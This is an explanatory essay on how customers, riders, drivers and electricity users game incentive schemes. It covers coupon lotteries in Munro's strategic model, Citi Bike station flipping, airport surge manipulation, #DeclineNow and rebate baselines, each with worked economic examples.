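In January 2026, Chinese regulators banned platforms from using data profiles to charge people different prices for the same thing. Guo expects platforms to show everyone the same price but give larger coupons to new users than to existing ones. If she is right, the ban will give people more reason to look like new customers.

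Tips of this kind spread fast. Posts under a Chinese tag meaning "gathering wool", slang for collecting discounts, have drawn more than 5 billion views, according to Sixth Tone's *On E-commerce Platforms, Young Chinese Turn Savings Into Sport*. One student in the article competes with her friends to find the lowest price and will spend two hours looking. She does it partly for entertainment, so a company cannot assume that a tedious procedure will put her off.

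A trick can do damage even if it fails. If thousands of travelers who would have paid full fare start complaining because of a story they read, a platform can no longer use complaints to identify the travelers who really are sensitive to price.

### Threatening to cancel

Subscribers have a more reliable method, because many companies openly make their best offers to customers who are about to leave. SubScan's *How to Get a Subscription Retention Discount Instead of Cancelling*, a guide from a company that sells a subscription tracker, advises people to start cancelling if they want to keep a service but pay less for it, since many discounts appear only during the cancellation process.

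Software for making such offers is widely available. Stripe's *Retention rules* explains how a business that uses the payment company's software can show a discount to customers who have started to cancel but haven't finished. Triggering the offer is about as easy as abandoning a shopping cart, because starting to cancel takes a few clicks and a subscriber who sees no offer can back out and keep the subscription.

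Companies limit how often a customer can get a discount by pretending to leave. Stripe lets each customer redeem a retention discount only once. Amazon's *Retention Offers*, the terms for developers who sell subscriptions through its app store, limits customers to one offer per subscription in 12 months and excludes anyone who is not paying full price. These limits cap the loss from each bluffer, but they do not help a company tell a first-time bluffer from someone who is really leaving.

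A company may still profit despite the bluffers. Suppose a streaming service costs $15 a month and offers three months at half price to anyone who starts to cancel. Each bluffer costs the service $22.50. A subscriber who really was leaving and now stays for a year brings in $157.50, and serving one more viewer costs very little. The offer therefore makes money as long as there are fewer than seven bluffers for every subscriber it saves. But it may save few subscribers, because customers at high risk of leaving are often not the ones an offer will persuade, as Ascarza's experiments showed.

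Newspapers have long given discounts to subscribers who call to complain. In *Handling Angry Customers*, Kanuri and Andrews (2019) studied what happens after subscribers complain about papers that really did fail to arrive. Those who received a temporary price cut were less likely to renew, Nieman Lab reports. This is probably because the full price looks like an increase to someone who has been paying less. Nieman Lab's suggestions for publishers include discounting the renewal itself and regularly reminding subscribers of the full price. A discount for complaining can therefore lose money even when every complaint is honest.

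### A model of the coupon game

None of this evidence shows what a shop should do once customers know its rule. If the shop keeps paying everyone who leaves a cart, it wastes money on always-buyers, but if it stops, it loses the persuadables. Evan Munro, an economist then at Stanford, worked out the best response in *Treatment Allocation with Strategic Agents*, a paper published in a journal in 2025.

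The model is a four-step Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the others respond to it.

1. The seller announces a rule, which gives the probability of a coupon for each kind of behavior it can observe.
2. Each customer chooses how to behave, knowing the rule.
3. The seller hands out coupons at random according to those probabilities.
4. Customers buy or do not buy, and the seller counts its profit.

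In the simplest version, a customer picks the behavior x that maximizes

V π(x) − C(x),

where V is what a coupon is worth to that customer, π(x) is the probability that behavior x earns one, and C(x) is the cost of behaving that way. For an always-buyer who would normally pay at once, C is the manipulation cost of leaving the cart and waiting.

Munro gives an example in which a product earns the shop $10 at full price and $5 with a coupon. Half the customers are always-buyers. The other half are persuadables, who never buy without a coupon and have a 75% chance of buying with one. The coupon therefore raises the shop's expected profit on a persuadable by $3.75 and lowers its profit on an always-buyer by $5.

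The shop cannot tell persuadables from always-buyers, but it can see who leaves a product in the cart for more than a few minutes. Persuadables always do this, while always-buyers do it only if the coupon is worth the trouble, which costs each of them between $0 and $10, with every amount equally likely.

Let d be the share of cart-leavers who get a coupon. The coupon saves an always-buyer $5, so leaving the cart is worth 5d dollars on average. Always-buyers who would accept the trouble of leaving for less than 5d dollars will leave, and they are a fraction d/2 of the group. Half of always-buyers therefore leave their carts if every cart-leaver gets a coupon, and a quarter do if half of cart-leavers get one.

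Profit per customer follows in three parts.

- With no coupons at all, the shop earns $10 from the half who always buy, or $5 per customer.
- Coupons for persuadables add ½ × d × $3.75, or 1.875d.
- Coupons for always-buyers subtract ½ × d/2 × d × $5, or 1.25d². The d appears twice because it determines both how many always-buyers leave their carts and what share of those get a coupon.

The total is

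5 + 1.875d − 1.25d².

The table shows what this means for a shop with 1,600 customers, 800 of each type.

| Share of cart-leavers paid | Always-buyers who leave their carts | Coupons to always-buyers | Coupons to persuadables | Total profit | Profit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | $8,000 | $5.000 |
| 25% | 100 | 25 | 200 | $8,625 | $5.391 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 400 | $9,000 | $5.625 |
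| 75% | 300 | 225 | 600 | $9,125 | $5.703 |
| 100% | 400 | 400 | 800 | $9,000 | $5.625 |

If always-buyers never changed their behavior, the shop would pay every cart-leaver and make a profit of $6.875 per customer. Gaming reduces that to $5.625, which removes two-thirds of the profit the coupons would otherwise have added. By changing d, the shop can raise its profit to at most $5.703, which it does by paying a random 75% of cart-leavers.

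### Why a lottery helps

When the shop pays 75% of customers instead of everyone, it withholds 200 coupons from persuadables and loses $750. It also gives always-buyers 175 fewer coupons, which saves $875, so it gains $125 overall.

Of those 175 coupons, 100 are saved because a quarter of the 400 always-buyers who were leaving their carts would now lose the lottery. That saves $500, which does not make up for the $750. The other 75 coupons, worth $375, are saved because the lower odds persuade 100 always-buyers to stop leaving their carts. This change in behavior turns a loss of $250 into the gain of $125.

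Lower odds of a reward can deter always-buyers but not persuadables. In the example, persuadables leave their carts whatever the odds, because they do not want the product at full price. Always-buyers have to go to some trouble for a chance of $5, so fewer of them leave their carts as that chance shrinks.

The gain is modest. Gaming costs the shop $1.25 per customer, and the lottery recovers about 8 cents of it. Customers lose much more than the shop gains. By Munro's formulas, the average benefit to a customer, after subtracting the trouble of waiting, falls from $2.50 when every cart-leaver gets a coupon to about $1.76 under the lottery. (His own table has $1.875, which does not follow from the formulas, but the direction is the same.)

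How much a lottery helps depends on how easy it is to trigger the coupon. Suppose leaving a cart costs each always-buyer between $0 and some maximum K in trouble, with the rest of the example unchanged. Profit becomes 5 + 1.875d − (12.5/K)d², and the best d is 0.075K, up to a limit of 1. Once K reaches about $13.33, the shop should give the coupon to everyone who leaves a cart. At that point, 37.5% of always-buyers leave their carts to get the coupon, but the shop still earns more by giving it to them than by denying it to some persuadables.

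If K is $5, every always-buyer leaves the cart when a coupon is certain, and profit falls to $4.375 per customer, less than the shop would earn without coupons. A shop that noticed this might cancel the program. Always-buyers would then go back to paying at once, only persuadables would leave their carts, and coupons would look profitable again. Munro points out that there is not always a stable rule that pays exactly the groups with positive uplift, and this is one example. A lottery that gives coupons to 37.5% of cart-leavers avoids the problem and earns about $5.35.

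Munro suggests that Alibaba might have raised its revenue by sending coupons to a random 80% of the customers who left products in their carts. The experiment gives little support for this. In his example, a lottery is worthwhile only if more than 37.5% of always-buyers would game a guaranteed coupon. At Alibaba, the researchers measured a 0.41% increase in the share of viewed products that went into carts. The threshold would be different with Alibaba's real margins, and a permanent program would attract more gaming than a trial, but gaming would have to increase a great deal before it made sense to deny coupons to a fifth of these customers.

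A lottery also works only if customers know about it. If they hear that abandoned carts earn coupons but don't realize that a quarter of those carts get nothing, just as many always-buyers will abandon their carts as before. In the example, profit is then 5 + 0.625d, and the shop should pay everyone. Munro allows for customers who misjudge the odds, and for others who dislike uncertainty and are therefore easier to deter.

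He also assumes that an always-buyer who waits and gets no coupon then buys at full price. Some real shoppers would go to a competitor or forget. The shop would then miss a $10 sale to someone who had been ready to pay, and the lottery would look worse.

Most systems use many signals or a continuous score instead of a single yes-or-no trigger. Munro therefore analyzes a second version in which each customer has a natural level of hesitation that the shop can see, and always-buyers can exaggerate theirs at a cost that rises with the square of the exaggeration. If nobody exaggerates, the best rule is close to a sharp cutoff and earns $5.72 per customer. When always-buyers respond to that rule, those just below the cutoff move above it and profit drops to $5.49. Raising the chance of a coupon gradually with the hesitation a customer shows earns $5.55. This recovers about a quarter of the loss,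 a larger share than in the simple example.

### Why an ordinary A/B test misses the best rule

An A/B test is another name for a randomized trial with two groups. To check its coupons, the shop in the example could keep paying nearly all cart-leavers and withhold the coupon from a small random holdout group. When every cart-leaver expects a coupon, two-thirds of them are persuadables and one-third are always-buyers. The test would find that a coupon adds an average of

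⅔ × $3.75 − ⅓ × $5 = $0.83

to profit. Since that is positive, the shop would conclude that it should go on paying everyone. The test is accurate, but it answers the wrong question. It measures what coupons do to the people who left their carts under the present rule, and the shop needs to know who would leave a cart under a different one.

The effect of a slightly higher d on profit per customer can be split into

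(1.875 − 1.25d) − 1.25d.

The part in brackets is the effect of giving more coupons to people who already leave their carts. The last term is the cost of more always-buyers starting to leave theirs. When d is 1, the part in brackets is +$0.625 and the last term is −$1.25, so the shop would gain by lowering d. The A/B test measures only the part in brackets. Multiplying its 83 cents per cart-leaver by the 75% of customers who leave carts gives the same $0.625.

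A test before the program begins misleads the shop even more. Only persuadables leave their carts at that stage, so each coupon in the test adds $3.75. The shop therefore expects to earn $6.875 per customer, but it will earn $5.625 once people have learned the rule.

Testing two rules side by side may not show the shop how customers would adapt to each one. Suppose it sends coupons to all cart-leavers in one random half of its customers and to 75% of cart-leavers in the other. Customers hear from articles, friends and social media that the shop sends coupons to people who wait, but they are unlikely to find out which half they are in. Munro's solution is to apply one rule to everybody for a while, give people time to adjust, record the profit and then try another rule. But sales also change with the seasons, so a better month may have nothing to do with the rule. If separate communities don't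 share tips, the shop can try different rules in them at the same time.

Munro chooses which rule to try next using Bayesian optimization, a standard method for finding the best setting of something that is expensive to test. A program estimates the profit from every possible rule and how uncertain each estimate is. It then tries a rule whose estimated profit is high or very uncertain, and updates the estimates. The method doesn't require a theory of why customers behave as they do, but it assumes that profit changes smoothly with the rule and that customers respond to the current rule without planning ahead. It doesn't address the case where customers plan ahead and the company keeps retraining its model.

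Finding the best rule this way takes many customers. In the coupon example, average profit per customer differs by 8 cents between paying everyone and paying 75%, while the profit on a single customer is $0, $5 or $10. The shop would need about 30,000 customers under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large platform can get that many in an afternoon, but it would still have to wait for customers to learn about each new rule.

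A holdout group can also act as a lottery. If a shop measures uplift by permanently withholding coupons from a random 25% of customers who abandon their carts, and customers know this, the shop is already using the best rule in Munro's example.

### When imitation helps the payer

People can change their behavior to qualify for an offer without costing the payer money. Munro describes a company that offers a product upgrade to customers who have completed a certification course. Half of its customers are advanced users who will buy the upgrade, which raises the profit on each from $5 to $10. The other half are basic users. The offer annoys them and lowers the profit on each from $5 to $1.

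Basic users never take the course, because it is a lot of work and they do not want the upgrade. Half of the advanced users would take it even without an upgrade offer. When completing the course also brings an offer, which they value at $5, the share rises to 75%. The company wants to make the offer to all of these additional users, and they raise its profit per customer from $6.25 to about $6.88. The company should make the offer to everyone who completes the course, because a lottery would only discourage advanced users from taking it.

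How the payer should respond to imitators depends on their uplift. If it is negative, as with customers who would buy anyway but abandon their carts to get an offer, the payer may do better with a lottery. Imitators with positive uplift are not gaming the system, and the payer should accept them.

The two examples differ in who finds the trigger worthwhile. The course is useful to advanced users and a burden to basic ones, so it separates them even when everyone knows the rule. An always-buyer who leaves a cart faces little more than a delay. Before spending anything, a company can therefore assess some of its risk by asking which customers would find the trigger easy and also want the reward.

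### An experiment with a math problem

Munro also tested whether a reward changes who displays the behavior that earns it. He ran a short survey on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, in two waves of 316 people. Everyone earned 10 cents. The survey asked people how much they liked math, on a scale of 1 to 5, and ended with an optional question asking for a solution of 2x² − 5x = 3 (either 3 or −0.5). A correct answer earned nothing extra in the first wave and a $1 bonus in the second.

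| | No bonus | $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone: share who solved it | 41% | 60% |
| People who like math (4 or 5) | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone else (1 to 3) | 29% | 48% |

The bonus raised the share of people who solved the problem by 19 percentage points among those with no particular liking for math. The standard error was about 5 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Among people who like math, the share rose by 16 points. Munro writes that the first group responded more strongly, but the 3-point difference has a standard error of almost 8, so the experiment cannot show which group responded more.

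The reward also made the answer a slightly worse guide to who likes math, though the raw percentages don't show this. In both waves, 59% of the people who solved the problem liked math. But the second wave happened to include more people who liked math, 49% compared with 43% in the first. If both waves had included the average of 46%, the share of solvers who liked math would have fallen from 62% to 56%.

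The survey had no equivalent of a purchase, so Munro assumed that giving the reward to someone who likes math is worth +5 to the payer and that giving it to anyone else is worth −6. With these values and a model of behavior fitted to the survey, the best rule gives the reward to 66% of the people who solve the problem.

That percentage depends on imprecise estimates as well as invented payoffs. The model requires an estimate of how much trouble the problem is to people who would not solve it for free. The highest cost is estimated at $4.13 for those who do not like math, with a standard error of $1.83, and $3.30 for those who do, with a standard error of $2.30. Munro tested his search method on simulated people who behaved as the fitted model predicts, with 2,000 in each of 500 rounds, and it quickly found a rule close to the best one. He never offered real people a 66% chance of the bonus.

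## Creating the shortage that the system pays to fix

A shopper who abandons a cart to get a coupon changes only what the shop infers about her. Other payments depend on a measured condition, such as an empty bike station or a lack of drivers at an airport, and go to people who help relieve it. Often the same people can also cause the condition and then collect a reward for ending it.

### When causing a problem pays

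Suppose a payer offers a reward R to whoever fixes a certain problem, and fixing it costs a person C_fix in time, effort and money. An honest worker takes the job if R is greater than C_fix. Someone who causes the problem first also has to bear the cost of doing that, C_cause. A full cycle of causing and fixing the problem makes a profit if

R > C_cause + C_fix.

If the payer sometimes catches and punishes people who do this, the expected penalty goes on the right-hand side too.

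The payer therefore has to keep R above C_fix, or nobody will do the work, and below C_cause + C_fix, or people will cause problems so they can be paid to fix them. The gap between those limits is C_cause, so when a problem is cheap to cause, almost any reward that attracts honest workers will also attract people who cause it.

Preventing this is harder when some problems cost less to fix than others. Say a problem costs $4 to fix in most places and $1 in a few, and the payer offers $5 everywhere because it cannot tell the places apart. Someone who spends $1 to cause the problem and then fixes it only breaks even in an ordinary place but makes $3 each time in a cheap one, so people who create problems will choose the ones that are cheapest to fix.

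### Flipping bike stations in New York

Citi Bike, New York's bike-share system, often has too many bikes at some stations and none at others. Lyft, which operates the system, moves bikes by truck. Since 2016, members called Bike Angels have also earned rewards for riding bikes to where they are needed. *The Hustlers Who Make $6,000 a Month by Gaming Citi Bikes* (Maag, 2024), a New York Times story, describes how a few Bike Angels turned earning these rewards into a business.

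The reward depended on need. Taking a bike from a full station earned up to four points, and docking it at an empty one earned up to four more. Anyone who moved at least four bikes in 24 hours got triple points. Lyft paid 20 cents a point, so a single ride could earn at most 24 points, or $4.80.

At 10 a.m. on a Tuesday in August 2024, seven riders met at the station at Broadway and 53rd Street to do what riders call station flipping. Each rode a bike one block to Seventh Avenue, docked it, ran back and took another. By 10:14 the Broadway station was empty and the Seventh Avenue station was full. The scores changed at 10:15, and the riders began to earn $4.80 for each bike they brought back.

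According to Citi Bike's help page, scores change only every 15 minutes, starting on the hour. Between updates, riders earned as much for the last bike they brought to the Broadway station as for the first, although by then the station was no longer short of bikes. Once they had moved all the bikes back, the Seventh Avenue station was empty, and after the next update Citi Bike would pay them to ride the other way. After the first 15 minutes, every ride that fixed one shortage also caused the next, so C_cause was close to zero.

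Fixing the shortage also took little besides time and effort, because a membership covers rides of up to 45 minutes on regular bikes (Nessen, 2026, *NYC Citi Bike rides to be capped at $3.65 for members*). The newsletter Now I Know's *The Loophole That Gets You Paid for Riding a Bike* assumes that a fast rider could move a bike every five minutes. At $4.80 each, that is $43.20 in the first hour, when a quarter of the rides set up the shortage, and $57.60 in each hour after that. These are upper limits, because ordinary customers also disrupt the balance by taking and returning bikes.

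The maximum reward made more sense for ordinary journeys, since a full station is seldom a block away from an empty one. By flipping stations, the riders could earn it with as little work as possible. They needed a group to do this, because at a bike every five minutes, one person can move only three bikes before the scores change, while seven people can move 21.

Maag writes that a rider could earn $6,000 a month under ideal conditions and with a lot of work. Mark Epperson, an actor who took part, told FOX 5 NY's *Lyft cracking down on Citi Bike riders cashing in big* that he made $1,000 to $2,000 a month over the summer and that some others made $7,000 or $8,000. These totals probably include ordinary Bike Angel work, which could also pay well. The top-ranked Angel collected 19,394 points, worth about $3,880, in the first 18 days of September, when flipping had mostly stopped.

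Very few of New York's tens of thousands of Bike Angels flipped stations. A Lyft spokesman put the number at fewer than ten, while FOX 5 NY describes Epperson and 10 to 15 others moving bikes together. Even if ten people each made $8,000 a month, Lyft would have paid them $80,000 a month in total.

In late August, Lyft emailed riders whose points seemed to come from flipping and warned that it could remove them from the program. A few days later, six of them were back at the Broadway station but riding longer routes. One Wednesday in September, people watching an independent online map of the stations saw the old pattern again. The Broadway station had 77 bikes at 10:00. Four minutes later, 22 had gone and 31 bikes had appeared a block away. The docks kept filling and emptying for three hours.

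Now I Know reports that Lyft also halved the cash value of a point. That lowers a flipper's maximum hourly earnings to about $29, but it cuts honest Angels' pay by the same proportion. Flipping still pays better than a longer ride for the same points.

### Whether the riders broke a rule

One of the riders asked Maag how they could be cheating, since Lyft was free to change the algorithm. He had a point under the published rules. According to Citi Bike's help page, a trip earns nothing if it starts at a station that needs bikes or ends at one that needs free docks. A flipper's paid rides break neither rule, and the page doesn't ban flipping. Several Angels told Maag that Lyft had tolerated the practice for years. David Shmoys, a Cornell data scientist who helped design the system, told FOX 5 NY that flipping was not illegal, though Lyft never intended it.

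The practice was gaming rather than fraud, because the riders rode real bikes under their own names. After Lyft objected in its August email, anyone who continued was disobeying an instruction from the company that paid them.

Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford philosopher who studies the ethics of algorithms, sided with the riders. He told Maag that Bike Angels do essential work for Lyft without the benefits its employees receive, and that he was pleased to see a few of them take back some control. His argument doesn't address the customers who arrive at a station that someone has just emptied.

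The harm to those customers was probably small, though, because the stations were close together, which also made flipping easy. A reader commenting on Schneier (2024), *Hacking the “Bike Angels” System for Moving Bikeshares*, pointed out that a customer who finds one station empty can walk a block to the full one. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, suggests in the post that Lyft look for the pattern in its data and ban people who flip deliberately. The pattern should be easy to find, since the same few accounts carry bikes back and forth between two neighboring stations.

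### Going offline at the airport

Ride-hailing companies raise fares when there are too few drivers to meet demand. This practice, called surge pricing, is supposed to attract more drivers. In 2019, the Washington television station WJLA reported in *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges* that drivers at the airport were creating the shortage themselves. It said that 120 to 150 drivers would gather in a parking lot and turn off their apps together for a minute or two, several times a night. When the fare had risen far enough, they turned the apps on again.

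Youn and Theodorou (2019) report in *Lyft says drivers tampering with surge pricing could be booted* that, according to one driver, they did this five minutes before planes landed and gained $10, $12 or sometimes $19 a ride. Lyft replied that this breaks its guidelines and that drivers can lose their accounts for it. Uber said it was neither widespread nor permissible. Drive United, a drivers' group, did not deny the practice and said that drivers were working together within the companies' terms to cover their basic needs.

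The scheme easily passes the profit test if everyone joins in. The drivers were waiting in the lot anyway, so they gave up almost nothing by going offline for a minute. But each driver risked losing passengers to others who stayed online.

*Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this danger with a game for two drivers. They have an average of D customers between them, where D is between 1 and 2. If both stay online, each gets a customer with probability D/2 and earns the base fare. If one goes offline, the fare rises. The driver who stayed online is sure to get a customer at the higher fare, and the other comes back and gets a second customer with probability D − 1. If both go offline, the fare rises to its maximum and they share the customers equally. The model assumes that drivers can return and accept a ride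 before the fare falls again.

With S drivers online and fewer drivers than customers, the fare is

base fare + maximum surcharge × (D − S)/D.

The table shows what a driver can expect to earn if the base fare is $10 and the maximum surcharge is $5.

| Average customers for two drivers | Both stay online | Staying online while the other goes offline | Going offline while the other stays online | Both go offline |
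|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $6.00 | $10.83 | $2.17 | $9.00 |
| 1.6 | $8.00 | $11.88 | $7.13 | $12.00 |
| 1.8 | $9.00 | $12.22 | $9.78 | $13.50 |

With 1.2 customers, each driver does better by staying online, whatever the other does. Both would earn more if both went offline, but neither can trust the other to do it. With 1.6 customers, each driver does best by copying the other, so a short conversation in a parking lot can be enough for them to agree on what to do. With 1.8 customers, each driver does better by going offline, whatever the other does, so they don't need an agreement.

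Reagan National had more than a hundred drivers, so one driver going offline alone would hardly have changed the fare. Coordination mattered more there than in the game, and the parking lot made it easier because drivers could talk and see what the others were doing.

The researchers also simulated 160 drivers under steady demand. During rush hours, when trips took longer, fares stayed high without anyone going offline. At other times, the drivers produced short, repeated price spikes like those at Reagan National. But the simulated drivers followed a strategy that maximizes their joint earnings, so the simulation shows what prices look like if drivers cooperate. It does not test whether real drivers would.

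Schröder and colleagues recorded about 28 million Uber fare estimates on 137 routes in 59 urban areas between May 31 and June 25, 2019. At Reagan National, they found repeated late-evening price spikes with no apparent connection to the number of seats on arriving planes, which suggests that changes in demand did not cause them. This also fits poorly with the driver's claim that drivers timed their shutdowns to landings. If drivers did cause the spikes, they were still doing so weeks after the television report.

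Prices followed a similar pattern in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai. The researchers think drivers probably caused those spikes too, but acknowledge that the similarity does not prove it. They had no data on how many drivers were online, which only the company can see.

The researchers write that capping the surcharge is not an effective response and may backfire where passengers are very sensitive to price, probably because a smaller surcharge drives fewer of them away and so makes going offline less risky. In the simple game with fixed demand, however, a cap can work. If the maximum surcharge in the table were $1 instead of $5, two drivers with 1.8 customers would both do better to stay online.

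### How surge pay affects which trips drivers accept

Drivers can also create a shortage while staying online, by turning down trips that pay badly. Which trips pay badly depends on how the company calculates the surge. A multiplicative surge raises every fare by the same percentage, while an additive surge adds the same number of dollars to each. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2019) sets out the theory behind Uber's change from multiplicative to additive surge. Nazerzadeh worked at both Uber and the University of Southern California.

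Suppose drivers normally earn 50 cents a minute, and a surge that doubles fares is about to end. A 10-minute trip pays $10 and a 40-minute trip pays $40. A driver who takes the short trip and then works the other 30 minutes at the ordinary rate earns $25 in total. A driver who takes the long trip earns $40 in the same time, because the doubled rate applies to the whole trip even after the surge ends. Drivers can therefore earn more by refusing short trips in the hope of getting a long one.

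If the surge instead adds $10 to each fare, the short trip pays $15 and the long one $30. The driver with the short trip again earns $15 more afterwards, so both drivers end up with $30 and neither has a reason to be choosy. The example leaves out waiting time and assumes that each driver gets only one surge trip.

When a surge lasts for hours, a driver can collect the extra $10 many times by taking short trips, and so has a reason to refuse long ones. Garg and Nazerzadeh find that the multiplicative form works better in that case. The additive form works better when surges are short and rare, as they usually are in the data.

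The two researchers tested the idea on 503,383 trips by 3,811 drivers for RideAustin, a nonprofit company in Texas that paid a multiplicative surge. They matched each driver who accepted a trip with another who was free nearby at that moment, and compared the two drivers' earnings over the next 90 minutes. As the surge rose, only long trips became more valuable. Even during high surges, drivers would often have earned more by refusing a short trip.

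They then recalculated everyone's pay with an additive surge that cost the same in total. During high surges, this raised the value of short trips by about $15 an hour. They assumed that drivers would have taken the same trips under the new rule, so the result measures the change in incentive but not how drivers responded to it.

Additive surge pricing gives drivers less reason to refuse particular trips, but it does not stop them from going offline together. Either kind of surge rises when drivers go offline, and additive surge pays every driver who comes back the same bonus.

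### Refusing low offers together

DoorDash, the largest food-delivery company in the United States, offers each order to a driver for a stated amount of pay. Two drivers in Pennsylvania, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, noticed that when one driver refused an order, another seemed to get the same order for slightly more. In 2019 they started #DeclineNow, a campaign to persuade drivers to refuse anything under $7. VICE's *Organized DoorDash Drivers' #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay* reports that the campaign's Facebook group had more than 26,000 members, and Bloomberg's *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021) reports that it had 40,000 by April 2021.

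A driver who refuses an order raises its price only for the next driver, so she gains only if others do the same for her. *Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) models this. Each order goes to a driver chosen at random. Members of the campaign refuse it if it pays less than their minimum, while other drivers accept any price. Each refusal raises the price by a small step δ, and the order is offered again until somebody accepts.

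If a share q of available drivers are members, and an order needs Z refusals to reach the minimum, the price rises on average by

δ × (q + q² + … + q^Z),

because the chance that at least k drivers in a row refuse the order is q^k. (This treats q as constant from one offer to the next.) Suppose an order starts at $3 and rises 25 cents with each refusal, so that it takes 16 refusals to reach $7. If half the drivers are members, the average rise is only about 25 cents. It is $1.83 if 90% are members and $3.68 if 99% are.

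Most of the benefit goes to drivers who don't refuse any orders. Even when 90% of drivers are members of the campaign, fewer than one in five of these orders reaches $7. Drivers outside the campaign take the rest, often at a price that members have already raised.

Whether members gain overall depends on how many drivers are looking for work. When there are more orders than drivers, a member who refuses a poor order soon gets a better one, and Sigg and colleagues find that taking part pays. When drivers outnumber orders, members lose work to nonmembers, and taking part may not pay. The researchers suggest that drivers organize in shifts, so that fewer compete for the same orders at any time.

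The campaign's moderators suspended members who questioned the $7 minimum, according to Slashdot's *DoorDash Drivers Game Algorithm To Increase Pay* (2021). They could not discipline drivers who had never joined. In Jalopnik's *DoorDash Drivers Game The App To Get Paid More*, the legal scholar Veena Dubal says that companies give bonuses to new drivers who don't know about the strategy, and that drivers who try to shift an algorithm are "always really disappointed in the end".

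Members said that their pay per order rose significantly, but Bloomberg found no reliable way to measure the campaign's effect. A driver who refuses every order under $7 will see a higher average on the orders she accepts even if DoorDash's prices never change, so she would have to compare her hourly earnings to know whether she gained. Trans.info's *DoorDash drivers betting on solidarity to beat algorithm and increase pay* reports that a few refusals made a great difference in Pennsylvania's Lehigh Valley, the small market where the founders worked. That fits the model, since a small group can be a large share of the drivers in a small market.

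DoorDash said drivers are always free to refuse orders, but coordinated refusals slow deliveries. It encouraged drivers to accept at least 70% of offers by awarding "Top Dasher" status to those who did. The campaign is closer to wage bargaining than to station flipping, because the customer still gets the meal, though DoorDash pays more than it would like.

Groups can have more influence over a system that learns from their behavior than over one that follows a fixed rule. Sigg and colleagues model DoorDash's pricing as a fixed rule and contrast it with earlier research in which even a small group gained considerable control over a machine-learning system by changing the data it trained on. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) finds that when two groups try this at once, one can sharply reduce the other's success. The experiments used systems that classify or recommend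 things, not systems that set pay.

### Raising the baseline for an electricity rebate

Some electricity programs pay customers to use less when power is scarce. To measure how much a customer has cut back, the program needs a baseline, which is an estimate of how much she would have used otherwise. A company that sends coupons can estimate this from a holdout group, but an electricity program often bases it on the customer's own recent use, which she controls.

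*Rational consumer decisions in a peak time rebate program* (2018) gives the usual payment rule. If b is the baseline, q is actual use during the event and r is the rebate for each kilowatt-hour, the customer receives

r × (b − q) if q is below b, and nothing otherwise.

The customer pays no penalty for using more than the baseline, so she can earn a larger rebate either by using less during the event or by using more beforehand. *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (2020) warns that customers may deliberately use too much energy for this reason.

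California's grid operator set the baseline at the average of the ten most recent days without an event, according to *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism* (2019). Under that rule, a customer who uses one extra kilowatt-hour during the measured hours on each of the ten days raises her baseline by one kilowatt-hour. If electricity costs p per kilowatt-hour, she spends 10p. She then earns an extra r at every event that uses this baseline, so with m such events she makes a profit if

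m × r > 10p.

If electricity costs 20 cents and the rebate is $1, the extra use costs her $2. She loses $1 if there is one event, breaks even at two and makes $1 at three. Several events in a row, as in a heat wave, help her because event days don't count toward the average, so her baseline stays inflated.

A customer may be able to game an electricity rebate program without wasting any electricity. Suppose she normally runs the dishwasher at 9 p.m. and moves it to 6 p.m., when the program measures use. If her price is the same all day, this costs her nothing. When the program offers a rebate for cutting use, she moves the dishwasher back to 9 p.m. and is paid for returning to her old habit. Until then, she adds to demand in the early evening, when the grid is usually under most strain.

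For a household this is a lot of trouble for a few dollars, but a factory could shift thousands of kilowatt-hours. The rule gives customers a reason to do this, but it is hard to say how many do without measuring that separately.

### Who can move the measurement

The electricity customer can act alone because her baseline depends only on her own use. In the other three cases, the price depends on what many people do, so most of the difficulty is getting enough of them to act together.

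| Case | Who can move the measurement | What it costs them | Need to coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citi Bike stations | A handful of fast riders | About 15 minutes of unpaid riding, then almost nothing | Yes, to move enough bikes before the next update |
| Airport surge fares | Most of the drivers waiting there | A few minutes offline and the risk of missing a passenger | Yes, unless passengers are plentiful |
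| DoorDash offers | Any driver, but only for the next one | The orders they refuse | Yes, across nearly all local drivers |
| Electricity baselines | Each customer alone | Up to ten days of extra or shifted use | No |

The bike riders had the easiest task because there were few of them, they worked side by side, and a rider who left the group early gained nothing from the others' work. But a driver at the airport who secretly stayed online could take a passenger at the higher fare, and a DoorDash driver outside the campaign could collect raises that members had given up orders to win.

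Delays in updating payments helped both the riders and the airport drivers. Citi Bike kept paying riders for up to 15 minutes after they had begun to relieve a shortage, and the airport drivers had to accept rides before the fare dropped. An electricity baseline reacts even more slowly because each day's use counts toward it for ten days.

Coordination also makes people easier to catch. Strangers spotted the bike riders on a public map, the airport drivers caused spikes in fares, and #DeclineNow recruited publicly. A household acting alone can run its dishwasher at 6 p.m. for two weeks and leave only meter readings that look much like those of a family that eats early.

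## Fake accounts and fake transactions

Someone can collect a new-customer bonus under an invented name without changing any real behavior, whereas a household that changes when it runs its dishwasher to raise an electricity baseline still has to run it. Companies intend to pay the bonus once per person, but their software counts accounts, so a person with ten accounts can collect ten bonuses.

If the bonus is B and an identity that the company will accept costs c, each fake account earns B − c. If the company blocks a share s of fake accounts before paying them, the average gain is

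(1 − s)B − c.

A shopper can abandon a cart to get a discount only when she wants to buy something, but a fraudster can open thousands of accounts, so even a profit of one dollar per account is worth collecting. A small fall in the cost of fake identities can therefore make fraud profitable and fill a program with fake accounts.

That cost depends on what the company checks. In China in 2015, a ready-made Uber passenger account cost 15 yuan (about $2.40) and came with a coupon worth 50 yuan, according to China Daily's *Phantom rides leave Uber drivers in a quandary* (2015). An identity that can pass a bank's checks on new customers costs at least about $200, according to Fadilpašić's *Web fraud enters a new age* (2026). Buying one to collect a single $10 bonus would lose money, but 21 such bonuses or one fraudulent loan would more than cover the price.

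### Why fake accounts look like ideal customers

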